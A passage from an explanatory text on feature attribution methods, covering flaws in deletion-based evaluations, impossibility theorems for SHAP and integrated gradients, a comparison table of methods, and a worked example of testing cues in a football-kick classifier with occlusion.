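Huang and Chan found another flaw, in metrics that remove words at random with probabilities set by the attribution scores. A method with high scores overall keeps more words, which makes its selection look more sufficient. In one test, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with about 18 for integrated gradients, and got the better result. When every method had to keep the same expected number of words, random scores came last on both models. But when the test removed the top-ranked words, random scores still did slightly better than attention on one model and gradient times input on the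 other. Value zeroing, which blanks out a token's internal representation and so resembles occlusion, wasn't consistently the best either.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attribution scores for 116 features inside a language model by changing the features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients were moderately good at finding which features mattered, with a correlation of about 0.26 in the linear part of the study. Neither method reliably showed whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

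New methods still rely on deletion tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets when scored by curves of this kind. This is good evidence that the method predicts the effects of removal, as long as the same ranking also wins with a different replacement.

### What the impossibility results rule out

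*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution scores can't reliably show how a model responds to changes near an input. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

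The theorem has two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a pixel. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly saying yes, and specificity the chance of correctly saying no, each for the least favourable model. Then

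specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Attribution scores can be no better than a coin flip for inferring how a model responds near an input. The proof starts with any behaviour near the input and changes the function between there and the baseline until the score takes any chosen value. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways near the input and have the same score.

For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values give *a* a score of ½ in both of the small functions above, a × b and min(1, a + b), but slightly reducing *a* changes the output of only the first. The plain gradient is right for both, giving *a* a score of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds at this task if the changes are small enough.

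An input can also score zero even though its complete removal would change the output. In the earlier example, the meaning of open hips depends on the kicking foot. Let *a* be 1 if the kicker's hips are open and *b* be 1 if he is right-footed, and let the output be a(2b − 1), where a positive number means "right". When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and removing *a* lowers it to 0. Yet both the Shapley value and the integrated gradient for *a* are 0, because its effects of −1 without *b* and +1 with it cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a published analysis of clinical trials for treating Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

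A theorem about the worst-case model doesn't prove that the scores fail on typical models, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients had close to the accuracy of guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, though, and scores for whole objects might be more reliable.

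Their remedy is to query the model repeatedly. If the model's output can't change too steeply, their formula implies that five random changes to one feature are enough to detect an effect of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05 more than 90% of the time. When ten features change together, the same detection rate takes roughly 20,000 queries. An occlusion experiment also queries the model directly, but it tests one particular large change. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but it can't show how the model responds to untested changes.

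*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that additive scores for separate features can't describe very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but scores for groups can. This is another reason to hide related cues together.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Model runs for *n* parts | Duplicate cues | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | What would a tiny change do? | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Can give both zero | Says little about removal |
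| Gradient times input | What would removal do if the slope stayed the same? | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Can give both zero | The slope usually changes |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each part add on the way from the baseline? | Weights | 20 to 50 passes | Share the credit | Depends on the baseline, and effects can cancel |
| Attention map | Where does a layer read from? | Attention weights | One forward pass | Depends on the head | The model may not use what it reads |
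| Single occlusion | What does removing this part do? | Outputs only | *n* + 1 | Misses both | The replacement can cause the effect |
| Shapley values | How much does each part add, averaged over all orders? | Outputs only | Up to 2ⁿ, or a sample | Share the credit | Hides how parts interact, and effects can cancel |

Integrated gradients needs 20 to 50 passes, according to Khakzar and colleagues. Occlusion needs far more when the parts are small. Hiding each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture one at a time would take over 50,000 runs. For six body parts, occlusion needs seven runs per clip, which is fewer than integrated gradients needs.

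It makes sense to use an attribution method that needs little compute to suggest cues, and then occlusion to test them. The engineer calculates integrated gradients on 200 clips that she won't use again, adds up the absolute values of the scores within each region, and then hides the regions with the highest totals, one at a time, in her 500 test clips.

| Region | Share of integrated gradients | Fall when hidden alone |
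|---|---|---|
| Kicking leg | 30% | 14 points |
| Hips | 20% | 1 point |
| Standing foot | 18% | 3 points |
| White advertising board | 15% | 0 points |

The leg ranks first on both measures. The hips and the foot have high attributions, but hiding either one alone hardly affects accuracy. This is typical of cues that duplicate each other, and hiding both together lowered accuracy by 18 points. The advertising board may have a high attribution only because white is as far as possible from the black baseline. To check, she hides it along with the leg. Accuracy falls by 14 points, the same as for the leg alone, so she has no evidence that the board matters.

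She should also hide a few regions with low scores, since integrated gradients can give zero to a cue that the classifier needs. If hiding one of them changes the prediction, the attribution is unreliable for this model, and a full grid of masks is worth the extra runs.

She can't calculate gradients or see attention weights for a language model that is available only through a company's interface. She can start by deleting whole sections and then split up the ones that matter, or use a smaller open model to suggest which passages to delete. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists both as existing ways to estimate the effect of each deletion with less computation. The open model may rely on different passages, so she still needs to test its suggestions on the model she wants to understand.
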